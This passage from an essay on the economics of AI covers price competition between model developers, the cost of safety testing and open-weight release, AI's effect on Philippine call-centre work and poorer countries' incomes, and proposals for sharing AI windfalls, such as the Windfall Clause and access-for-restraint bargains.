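AI that helps build its successor could matter more than either of these. METR estimated that Anthropic's systems were improving twice as fast as a year earlier. A leader that started three months ahead and then moved twice as fast as its rival for a year would finish 15 months ahead, measured at the rival's pace. The lead would shrink if the rival used AI in the same way, hired the leader's staff or learned from its products.

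Lock-in is the weakest of these forces so far. Switching models takes a company time, and employees get used to the one they have. But *The price of AI is crashing* (Martindale, 2026) argues that loyalty to one supplier has limited appeal when prices can fall so fast. A customer who signs a three-year contract at today's price may soon be paying many times the going rate.

The speed at which competitors catch up is the best evidence against a lasting monopoly. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. Larger open models are closer, and Raschka put the best Chinese one about three months behind in December 2026. That gap would have to widen before one company could keep most of the gains. If faster research starts to widen it, today's short lags will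 be a poor guide to future ones.

Even a short lead can cover the cost of training a model. In the ten-user market, a company with the only model makes about 21 a month before training costs, so it recovers the 40 it spent on training in about two months. A three-month lead earns it a modest profit before the price war begins. The company can earn another premium only if it is first again with its next model.

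### Who pays for caution

Short leads pass gains to users, but they also make safety testing expensive for the company that does it. If a rival is three months behind, a company that spends an extra three months on testing loses the whole period in which it could have charged premium prices. The delay would cost much less if the rival waited too, because the company could still charge those prices after release. For the same reason, a pact to slow down could serve as a cartel.

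Testing has direct costs too. Suppose that proper testing adds 10 a year to the cost of serving each user. If only one of the two companies in the example tests, it has to charge 30 to keep its margin, and every customer goes to its rival at 20. If it keeps its price at 20, it earns nothing towards the cost of training. A single seller with a profit of 210 could easily afford the testing, but nothing would force it to do it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. Such a duty may give a company a reason to be careful, but the careful company in the example still couldn't afford the testing.

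But if a rule requires both companies to test, both charge 30, eight people buy, and the companies just break even. Users pay most of the cost of testing and still have a surplus of 280, nearly three times what they had with a single seller. Competition has moved the money that could pay for caution to users, and a company acting alone can't recover it from them.

Customers might also pay for caution. Catalini and colleagues expect that as AI output becomes cheap, profits will move to whatever stays scarce, especially the ability to check that output and insure buyers against its mistakes. A bank might pay more for a system that makes fewer errors with its accounts, but it has less reason to pay for protecting strangers. Catalini and colleagues warn that companies can profit from unchecked systems while everyone else carries much of the risk.

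Long contracts for computing add to the pressure not to slow down. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. If it delays a model, it still has to make those payments on schedule while the revenue comes later. Chipmakers sell more when all their customers are racing, so their interests conflict with those of a company that wants to slow down.

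Open release involves a different risk. The owner of a closed model can correct it or shut it off after discovering a fault, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Suppose that releasing a model's weights is worth 100 a year to users for three years, but there is a 5% chance that the model has a dangerous ability its developer missed, which would let criminals do 1,000 of damage a year. If the developer could withdraw the model after a month, the expected damage would be about 4. Because it can't, the expected damage over the three years is 150.

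The release is still worthwhile in this example, since users gain 300, but testing for three months first would be better. If the tests found half of such dangers and the developer withheld the models that failed, users would lose about 32 in benefits and the expected damage would fall by about 81. Waiting helps only if no other developer releases a model with the same ability first. If one does, the careful developer loses its users and criminals get the ability anyway.

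## Call centres and catch-up growth: who can lose while the world gains

Cheap AI lowers the price of any work it can do, which hurts people who sell that work by the hour. In some countries, they are a large part of the economy. Outsourcing accounts for about 8% of the Philippines' national output, according to the Manila newspaper Inquirer, and much of it is answering calls and processing paperwork for foreign companies. Those companies may soon get the same service from software for much less. They don't intend to harm the Philippines, but its government can do little to stop them from switching.

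### Two counts of call-centre work

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the world's call-centre workforce 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such falls in the 62 earlier quarters on record, which go back to 2009.

The decline in call-centre jobs began in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, these jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared. Since then they have stalled or fallen, while other office jobs have kept growing. This comparison is better evidence of AI's effect than the global total, because a general slump would have hit both kinds of job. It isn't proof, because companies that hired too many agents during the pandemic might have cut back anyway.

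Revelio Labs also followed people in middle-income countries who left call centres for other work. Only 10.8% of them moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half moved into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Some of these people would have left without AI, so the figures don't isolate what happens to workers who lose their jobs to chatbots.

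The industry is still growing in the Philippines. Quiambao's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026) reports that the industry's association counted 1.68 million full-time workers in 2025, up from 1.62 million the year before, and expects 1.73 million in 2026.

Revelio Labs estimates worldwide employment in one occupation, largely from online professional profiles, while the association counts the staff of one country's industry, including back-office workers. Both could be right if companies are closing call centres at home and sending some of the remaining work to cheaper countries. Suppose the Philippines had 20% of the world's call-centre jobs. If the world total fell by 5.3% while the Philippine total grew by 4%, the other countries would have lost about 7.6% of their jobs. The Philippines can do well for a while in a shrinking industry by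 taking work from other countries.

Employment totals also can't show how many people the industry would have hired without AI, as the economist J.C. Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Newsbytes.PH (2026) reports that the sector's revenue rose from $31.7 billion to $33.9 billion in 2025, or about 3% more per worker. Even so, if AI helped each worker resolve 15% more problems, the price of resolving each one would have fallen by about 10%. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether this has happened.

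The industry itself expects growth to bring fewer new jobs. *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) reports its outlook for 2028, which is for revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion and 1.85 million to 2.14 million jobs across all outsourcing. The earlier target was 2.5 million jobs, and the low end of the new range is slightly below the 1.89 million of 2025. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrected an unrealistic target, which would have required employment to grow by 9.6% a year when it had been growing by 3.7%. He also warns that proposed American restrictions on offshore call centres could discourage hiring, which would be easy to mistake for an effect of AI.

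*Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a human agent and at pennies with an AI one. It says AI has been slow to replace human agents because the technology wasn't good enough and customers preferred people, and notes that some companies dismissed their agents and soon rehired them. Better AI could remove the technical obstacle fairly quickly.

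### How world output can rise while a country's income falls

A country's terms of trade are the price of what it sells abroad relative to the price of what it buys. If the price of answering a call halves while the price of imported wheat stays the same, a country that answers calls has to answer twice as many calls to buy the same amount of wheat. Its customers gain what the country loses on the calls they were already buying, so that part is zero-sum, like the price cuts in the market for AI models. The world still gains if the new technology produces more from the same resources.

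Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, model this with two kinds of input. A poorer country has only labour, while the rest of the world has labour and all the capital, which includes machines, software and specialised skills. World output is

$$Y = K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha},$$

where K is the world's capital and L its labour. Capital earns the share α of output and labour earns the rest. A labour-saving technology raises α, because capital takes over tasks that people used to do.

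Suppose the poorer country has 40 workers and the richer one has 60 workers and 200 units of capital. AI then raises α from 0.4 to 0.5:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 132.0 | 141.4 | +7% |
| Poorer country's income | 31.7 | 28.3 | −11% |
| Richer country's workers | 47.5 | 42.4 | −11% |
| Richer country's capital owners | 52.8 | 70.7 | +34% |

The outcome is positive-sum but not a Pareto improvement. The richer country gains 12.9 overall, while the poorer one loses 3.4 even though its people work as hard and as well as before.

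Two effects pull wages in opposite directions. Higher output makes every worker more valuable, but workers also receive a smaller share of that output. Korinek and Stiglitz show that a small rise in α lowers wages when

$$\frac{K}{L} < e^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

At an α of 0.4, a labour-saving technology lowers wages if there are fewer than about 5.3 units of capital per worker, and the example has only 2. When capital is more plentiful, the shortage of labour limits output, and the technology raises output enough that wages rise too.

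The loss may be temporary. AI makes capital more profitable, which encourages the owners of capital to accumulate more, and in the example wages return to their old level once the world has about a quarter more capital. Korinek and Stiglitz find that if capital and labour are the only inputs, workers generally come out ahead in the long run. But if production also needs an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, the owners of that input may take the gains and leave workers permanently worse off. Each further labour-saving invention also pushes wages down again, and several could arrive before enough capital has accumulated to offset the first.

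For the past half-century, poor countries have caught up mainly by selling the products of cheap labour, first clothes and simple manufactures and later services such as call centres. Korinek and Stiglitz fear that AI could stop this catch-up or even reverse it. They expect China to be among the winners because it no longer depends on cheap labour. Countries that have only begun to industrialise are in more danger, since AI may do the work they hoped to sell next. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest replacing export manufacturing with a mixed strategy that includes using AI to improve farming and services at home.

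### Samuelson's warning and Krugman's objection

Economists argued about a similar problem before AI. In a 2004 essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Paul Samuelson asked whether Chinese progress must benefit Americans. Americans enjoy cheaper imports if China gets better at making what it already exports. But if China gets better at making what America exports, the price of American exports falls and Americans can be permanently poorer, even though the world as a whole is richer. In his extreme case, the two countries become so alike that they have no reason to trade, and America loses all its gains from trade. Samuelson didn't recommend trade barriers, which can make such a loss worse.

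AI puts the Philippines in the position Samuelson feared for the United States. Americans bought customer service from the Philippines because American labour was expensive, and now they are learning to produce it with little labour.

Ten years earlier, Paul Krugman's *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession* (1994) had attacked the idea that countries compete as companies do. Coca-Cola sells almost nothing to Pepsi's workers, so one company's success is largely the other's loss. But countries are also one another's customers and suppliers, so when one becomes more productive, it offers the others a bigger market and better goods. Krugman added that a large country's living standards depend almost entirely on its own productivity, because it makes most of what it consumes. In the United States, for example, exports were then only about a tenth of the economy.

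Samuelson and Krugman disagree less than it seems. Samuelson showed that a trading partner's progress can hurt a country, and Krugman argued that for America this harm was small compared with the effects of what happened at home. Whether Krugman's argument applies to a smaller country depends on how much it exports and whether AI can do the work behind those exports. According to Revelio Labs, the head of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. If the price of all Philippine outsourcing fell by 25% and the volume stayed the same, the country would lose about 2% of its national output. It would break even if clients bought a third more, or if AI raised output in the rest of the economy by about 2.2%. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because some workers would find other jobs and foreign owners of call centres would bear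 part of it.

So the Philippines could lose on its largest service export and still gain from AI overall, depending on how much the other 92% of its economy benefits.

### Estimates of the gains by country

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), is the most detailed attempt to answer this for the whole world. It starts with an assumed boost to American productivity and scales it for each region by three factors. Exposure is the share of workers whose jobs overlap most with what AI can do. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is whether the region can get the chips, data and software. The paper multiplies the three together and feeds the results into the IMF's model of world trade, investment and prices.

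Because the factors multiply, a country that is weak on one gets little from the others. In services that don't cross borders, such as schools and hospitals, the United States scores 0.67 on exposure and 0.77 on preparedness, while low-income countries score 0.47 and 0.35. Low-income countries therefore get about 32% of the American boost. If restrictions halved their access, they would get 16%. If their preparedness rose to 0.5, about the level of many emerging economies, they would get 46%.

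Cerutti and colleagues ran the model with a high and a low assumption about productivity. Over ten years, AI adds nearly 4% to world output in the high scenario and 1.3% in the low one. The United States gains 5.6% and 1.9% respectively. China's gain is near the middle because more of its work is in factories, which are less exposed to AI. Advanced economies gain at least about twice as much as low-income countries. With limited access, the American gain is more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparedness narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

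Every region gains in absolute terms, and the poorest lose only relative to the rest. This result follows partly from the method, which treats AI as a boost to each region's productivity. Cerutti and colleagues say they don't model how AI replaces workers, and that their model doesn't explicitly include unemployment. In the simulations, rich countries' currencies lose value against those of poorer countries, because AI makes rich countries' domestic services cheaper. That would help people in poorer countries afford imports, whereas in Korinek and Stiglitz's model those countries' labour buys less abroad. Cerutti and colleagues cite Alonso and colleagues (2022), who did include robots that replace unskilled workers and found that output in developing countries might fall.

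The difference between the high and low scenarios comes from a dispute about the American economy. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI can profitably take over 4.6% of tasks within ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the figure at 30%, because they count 60% of tasks as exposed to AI and half of those as profitable to automate. Much of the evidence for these estimates dates from 2022 and 2023, when AI was far weaker, so even the high scenario may be too low. Faster progress would also make the omission of displaced workers more serious.

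Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, covers 56 economies and 16 industries, but it isn't a fully independent check because it measures countries' readiness with the same IMF index. The United Nations Development Programme was more hopeful. In *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), it suggested that AI could add around 2 percentage points a year to growth in Asia and the Pacific, whereas even the IMF's high scenario adds only about 0.4 points a year to world growth. It also warned that the gap between countries could widen.

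### Cheap expertise where experts are scarce

The hopeful case is that poor countries lack doctors, teachers and engineers far more than rich ones do, so a cheap substitute should be worth more there. An AI adviser would give people in a village with no doctor medical advice they otherwise couldn't get, whereas a patient in Boston can already see a specialist.

Some trials support this. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians with an AI assistant that warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it. Their patients weren't significantly more likely to report feeling better, so the benefit to health is less certain than the improvement in care. In Nigeria, World Bank researchers found that secondary-school pupils who spent six weeks in after-school sessions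 with a chatbot and a teacher scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test than pupils who got no extra lessons. That is a large effect for such a short programme, but ordinary tutoring might have achieved some of it.

Across three field experiments with nearly 5,000 software developers, an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%. One of the experiments took place at Accenture's offices in Southeast Asia.

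*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which AI assistance made customer-support agents 15% more productive on average, with the largest gains among the least experienced. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. Better tools can also help poorer countries to export. Fortune reports that automatic translation of eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%. It quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who thinks AI may now be having a similar effect by making it easier to hire workers who speak another language. If so, AI may bring call-centre workers more business before it eventually replaces some of them.

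Results were less encouraging in Kenya, where Otis and colleagues ran an experiment offering small-business owners an AI adviser over WhatsApp and found no effect on average. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. Advice helps people less when they can't tell which parts to follow or can't afford to carry it out.

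Many people can't use these tools at all. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that 750 million people have no stable electricity and more than two billion have no internet connection. He finds that many in developing countries worry less about AI being misused than about missing out on it. That worry seems right for most of the poorest countries, because they export little that AI can replace. According to the IMF paper, about 26% of jobs in low-income countries are highly exposed, compared with 42% in emerging economies and 60% in advanced ones. The countries most at risk of an outright loss are probably the emerging economies, which already sell office work abroad but own little of the technology.

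### Young workers in exposed jobs

Within countries, the first losers may be people who haven't been hired yet. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers in less exposed jobs, mostly because of weaker hiring. Punongbayan notes that they call this an early, descriptive indicator and don't claim that AI caused it.

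Other studies have found little effect on workers so far. In June 2026, Yale's Budget Lab reported no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment, and the International Labour Organization (ILO) concluded that large-scale displacement was still limited. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), cited in Ruan's review, found rapid adoption of chatbots but only small effects on earnings and working hours in the first years.

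These results can all be true. If the affected young people were 2% of the workforce, a 19% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by less than 0.4%, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. The Humlum and Vestergaard study also ended before the AI agents of 2026 were in wide use.

Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO* points out that nobody has published figures for Philippine outsourcing employment by age. The industry could therefore be growing while school leavers find it harder to get in, and the published totals would not show it. Revelio Labs cites an ILO paper which found that, in lower-income countries, the jobs most exposed to automation include many of the entry-level office jobs that have given women and young people a way into steady work.

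### Gains that could pay for the losses

Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. The example with 100 workers passes this test. Without compensation, the poorer country becomes 11% poorer, while the richer one gains 12.9. If the richer country paid the poorer one 4, it would keep 8.9 and the poorer country would be slightly better off than before, so AI would be a Pareto improvement for the two countries.

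Korinek and Stiglitz think governments could, in principle, raise the money for such payments without discouraging much useful effort. Many of the winners own something that AI made more valuable and did nothing to earn the increase, so a government could tax part of it. The richer country could use part of the 17.9 that its capital owners gained to repay its workers the 5.1 they lost. It has a tax system, and its voters might demand this.

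Workers in the poorer country can't vote in the richer one. No world government can tax capital owners in California to pay former call-centre agents in Manila, and Korinek and Stiglitz expect little political will for voluntary transfers. The payment of 4 would be about 3.5% of the richer country's income in the example, whereas rich countries give less than 0.5% of theirs in foreign aid. The poorer country could tax AI users within its borders, but in the example those users are abroad.

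Poorer countries also have little say in how fast AI arrives. Chesterman cites a UN advisory body that examined prominent international efforts to govern AI and found that the seven wealthy countries of the G7 were party to all of them, while more than a hundred countries were party to none. The United States and China could also decide whether to limit the pace of AI without consulting the Philippines. A slower pace would give Filipino workers more time to change jobs and their government more time to train them, though it would also delay any benefits for clinics and schools.

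Countries that gain from AI may later need help from those that lose, for instance to inspect data centres or stop a banned model from spreading. A government whose people have lost income to AI without compensation would have less reason to enforce safety rules that the winners wrote. Some proposals would have AI companies promise in advance to share any enormous profits, so that compensation wouldn't depend on rich countries' generosity later.

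## The Windfall Clause and other plans to share the proceeds

The best-known promise of this kind is the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company agrees to give away part of its profits if they ever become very large relative to the output of the whole world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, worked out how it might operate. Their illustrative version resembles an income tax, with a higher rate in each bracket:

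| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this bracket given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Profits above 1% of world output count as a windfall, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company that had ever earned so much. They imagine a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. Under the clause, it would give nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion. The total would be $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

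If that were shared equally among 10 billion people, each would get about $49, which wouldn't replace anyone's wages. But if it all went to the roughly 700 million people now in extreme poverty, each would get almost $2 a day.

In 2020 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to leave the lowest bracket. Nvidia's latest quarterly operating profit is equivalent to about $310 billion a year. With world output at roughly $120 trillion, Nvidia would now owe about $1.9 billion a year if it had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing, because they made losses. A clause signed only by AI model developers could therefore miss much of the money. It would also pay nothing if competition kept passing the gains to users, so it is best understood as insurance against one company keeping them.

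### Why a company might sign

Signing early costs a company very little, because it will probably never earn a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose a company has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion in 2060 and would then pay $488 billion every year from then on. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise costs $649 million today. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million in that year alone.

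In return, the company might attract staff and customers, and governments might be less inclined to tax it heavily or seize it. O'Keefe and colleagues cite an odd precedent from the Belgian Congo. The mining company Union Minière made so much from selling uranium for the atomic bomb that it feared nationalisation, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

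A company may not earn much goodwill with a promise that costs it so little. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the clause could reassure people even if it never paid out, as insurance does. That may be true, but only if people believed the company would pay.

The price also rises steeply as a windfall gets closer. If the company had a 20% chance of earning one and payments would start in five years, the same promise would cost it about $576 billion. A company that expected a windfall would therefore have the least reason to sign, even though it would have the most to share.

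The timing of the promise also affects how well it would stand up in court. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors may make charitable gifts if the gifts are reasonable. As a guide to what is reasonable, judges there have used a tax rule that lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its income. O'Keefe (2019) said in a talk that American courts had sided with the company in all seven cases in which shareholders challenged its giving. A windfall payment could go well above 10%, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually brought him $5.3 billion, over 50 times what the whole company had been worth earlier that year, but they were reasonable pay when Facebook granted them. This argument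 seems sound for a company that signs while a windfall is remote, but it would be much weaker for one that waited until a windfall was likely.

A company that had signed could still try to avoid paying by moving profits to a subsidiary, paying them out as dividends, or selling its AI to a company that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues think a well-written contract could prevent all three by counting subsidiaries' profits, making the payment a debt that comes before dividends, and treating the price of any sale as profit. A company that spent its income on more computers would be harder to catch, because it might never report a large profit.

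The contract also needs a court that can enforce it. A company that earned several per cent of world output might have more power than the government trying to make it pay. O'Keefe suggested basing the clause in a country with strong courts and police, but acknowledged that this didn't solve the problem.

### How a promise to share can make a race safer

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause mainly to spread wealth. It could also reduce the danger of a race, because teams in the 2013 race model take risks to avoid losing, and losing is less bad if the winner shares the proceeds. Bova, Müller and Harack added the clause to that model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*.

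In their version, the winner gives a share τ of its prize to good causes. Donation enmity, w, measures how much worse a team finds this than keeping the money. At w = 0 a team values the donation as much as the prize itself, and at w = 1 the donation is as bad as a disaster. If the AI works, the payoffs are

$$\text{Winner} = 1 - \tau w, \qquad \text{Loser} = (1-\tau)(1-e) + \tau(1-w).$$

The gap between them is (1 − τ)e. Dividing it by the winner's payoff gives the enmity that now drives the race:

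$$e' = \frac{(1-\tau)e}{1-\tau w}.$$

The rest of the model is unchanged, so its formulas give the effect of any pledge. Take two teams with µ = 1 and an enmity of 1 that know each other's capabilities, and let w be 0.4:

| Share given away | New enmity | Risk of disaster | Each team's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 67% | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.94 | 64% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 49% | 0.28 |
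| 90% | 0.16 | 15% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.60 |

Both teams do best by promising to give everything away. Each then gets 0.6 for certain, whereas without a clause it has a one-in-six chance of winning safely and otherwise gets nothing. But the company in the 2060 example gives away about 10% of its profit, and a pledge of that size lowers the risk in this race by only three percentage points. As drafted in 2020, the clause would do much more for fairness than for safety.

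Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that nobody risks being the only donor. Each team then compares a race in which everyone has signed with one in which nobody has. If the pledge is 100%, signing is worth 1 − w, so a team signs if w is no more than 1 minus what it would expect without the clause. That limit is 0.83 in the race above, 0.56 in a milder race with e at 0.5, and 0.97 in a race with five teams and e at 1. In the last case, teams would sign even if they thought the donations were nearly as bad as a disaster. Teams are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous because they expect less from it without the clause. Bova and colleagues advise against making a race more dangerous on purpose to get signatures, since the negotiations might fail.

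Teams might want to back out once they learned who was ahead. Suppose one leads by 0.2 and e is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety of 40%. With w at 0.4, a pledge of 71% is enough for complete safety. It raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.71 and the follower's from 0.20 to 0.57, so both would still want the clause. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe anyway would prefer no clause. Bova and colleagues found that teams in dangerous races seldom wanted to back out, and concluded that an early promise is credible. That conclusion covers only what teams want during the race. A team that has already won, and whose AI works, gains no further safety by paying.

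Another weakness is that everyone must sign, so a single company can block the clause by refusing, and a government can block it by forbidding its companies to take part. Under the same formulas, however, a leader can benefit from a promise that nobody else makes. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, e is 1, and the leader alone promises to give away half. If the AI works, a follower that accepts defeat then gets 0.3 instead of nothing, so it has less reason to overtake. The leader can raise its safety from 20% to 29%, and its expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.23. The follower's rises from 0 to 0.09, although it has promised nothing. This works only if the follower believes the promise and likes the causes that would get the money, and an American company's choice of charities might do little to reassure the Chinese government.

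### Would anyone need the whole prize?

If AI makes the world vastly richer, a share of the gains might be almost as good as all of them. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, bases a political strategy on this idea. If people expect total wealth to grow by 50%, they still have reason to fight over it, since a party that takes 90% of the new total leaves the other much poorer than before. If total wealth grows a thousandfold, even the party left with 10% is far richer than it was. Drexler calls a future in which nearly everyone is much better off "Paretotopia".

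The argument depends on how much people value further gains. Suppose a country has 1 now and could have 1,000 if it took everything AI made possible. It can accept half, or fight for the whole with an even chance of getting everything or staying where it is. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling is worth the same. The two choices are then worth

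$$\ln 500 \approx 6.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1000 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1 \approx 3.5.$$

The country should take the half unless it has at least a 90% chance of winning, even before counting any damage from the fight. If each extra unit were worth as much as the last, the half would be worth 500 and the fight 500.5, so the country would have little reason to prefer either.

A 2024 essay with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, notes that even a logarithmic utility function may overstate how greedy people are. Someone with $100,000 a year would usually care much more about getting $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, although both doublings count equally on a logarithmic scale.

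Sharing would also cost the winner little. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) calculate in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its size, 5% of output would pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. They add that it may hardly matter whether an extremely rich state gives away 0.1% of its output or 10%, as long as it gives something.

They also argue for agreeing early, while nobody knows who will win. A company that might lose has reason to want a rule that protects losers, much as people buy fire insurance before they know whose house will burn. Bostrom's "common good principle", that advanced AI should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, would be easier to accept then. The psychologist Joshua Greene, quoted by the Future of Life Institute (2018), likewise wanted the commitment made "before we know who really has it".

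The weak point of these plans is that some things people want don't grow with the economy. However rich the world becomes, only one country can have the strongest army, and only half of all people can have above-average status. Suppose a country values an outcome as the logarithm of its own wealth minus ψ times the logarithm of its rival's, where ψ is the rivalry weight. At ψ = 0, it needs a 90% chance of winning before it will fight for everything. That threshold falls to 63% at ψ = 1/2 and 50% at ψ = 1.

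Bostrom and colleagues think power has diminishing returns too, and suggest that most people would rather have certain control over their own life than a 10% chance of control over ten lives. That seems right about most people, but the heads of governments and AI companies have often spent their careers seeking power over others. The 2024 essay accepts that the desire for such power "remains problematic". It also says that countries could build defences good enough to make a rival's wealth harmless, but leaves the details to further work. Abundance would remove much of the reason to fight over money, but it wouldn't protect a country from a neighbour that could disarm it.

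### Promises the winner may not keep

A country that accepts a share also has to trust the winner to hand it over. Political scientists who study war know this problem. War is destructive, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In 1995 James Fearon gave three reasons why rational states might fight anyway: they may misjudge each other's strength, the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide, or they may be unable to commit themselves to the settlement. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argued that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems too, and that when commitments fail, the cause is usually a large, rapid shift in power.

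Suppose two countries divide 1 unit of wealth a year. The country behind in AI has an even chance of winning a war today, and war would destroy a fifth of the wealth, so fighting now would bring it 0.4 a year on average. After its rival builds superintelligence, its chance of winning falls to 10%, and it can then insist on only 0.08 a year. If each year counts for 90% as much as the one before, a war now is worth 4 in total to the country that is behind, while peace is worth at most 1.72, even if the rival hands over its whole share this year.

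The rival would gladly promise more in later years, since peace preserves 2 units of value that war would destroy. But Powell explains that a side that has become stronger may want to break such a promise, and certainly will if the shift in power is large and fast enough. The weaker country expects this, so it attacks while it still can. *The Manhattan Trap* predicted the same reaction to an American superintelligence project.

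Abundance helps the country left behind if it keeps some bargaining power. In an economy a thousand times larger, an 8% share would be 80 times today's total annual output, far more than the country could get by fighting over today's wealth. But if its rival gained a decisive advantage, its chance of winning a war could fall to zero, and it would depend entirely on the rival's goodwill. A little goodwill would be enough, since even a tiny share would make the country rich, but few governments would stake their country's survival on it.

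A company's promise to share its windfall is more believable if the company hands something over before it wins. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a version of the clause in which a charity holds bonds that turn into shares once profits reach the windfall level. They also want companies to start making small payments well before then, so that they can't easily deny later that they meant to be bound.

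A company can change a promise to share its profits before any payment is due, as OpenAI did. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything further going to the non-profit that controlled the company. O'Keefe and colleagues cited this as a precedent for the clause. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about 26% of the company. This probably leaves the non-profit better off if OpenAI does fairly well, because investors were paid first under the old rules. If OpenAI earns a windfall, the non-profit will get roughly a quarter of it instead of nearly all. But the company can't take back the non-profit's shares as easily as it changed the cap.

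### Access in return for restraint

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that a leading country could offer others: the means to build AI, such as chips and data; the use of finished systems; and part of the profits or tax revenue. Some governments and international bodies want such sharing in order to reduce poverty or make poorer countries less dependent on foreign technology. A leading country may share for a more self-interested reason, to get other countries to follow its safety rules.

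Suppose a country could gain 3 by starting its own frontier AI programme, but the programme would expose the rest of the world to expected harm worth 5. The leading country offers it access to AI services worth 4, which cost 1 to provide, as long as it doesn't start the programme. Both are better off. Neither has to trust a promise about the distant future, because the leader can cut off access if inspectors find a secret programme, and the other country can start its programme if the access stops. The arrangement fails if the leader might soon be so far ahead that starting late would be pointless.

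If the leader shares chips or model weights, rather than money or access it can cut off, it could help the recipient build the system that the agreement was meant to prevent. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing could spread dangerous abilities or intensify competition, and that a powerful country could use access to coerce others. The ability to cut off access makes it safer to share, but also makes the recipient dependent on the country that controls it.

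The closest precedent is the bargain over nuclear technology. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing its civilian uses under international supervision. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they can share in civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

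President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty probably helped, but many countries also had allies to protect them, and nuclear weapons are expensive, so it's hard to tell how much the offer of technology contributed.

The failures of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are easier to trace. India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Many other governments think the nuclear powers broke a promise by keeping their weapons, but they have had no way to make them disarm. A country without superintelligence might likewise have no way to collect its share of the proceeds.

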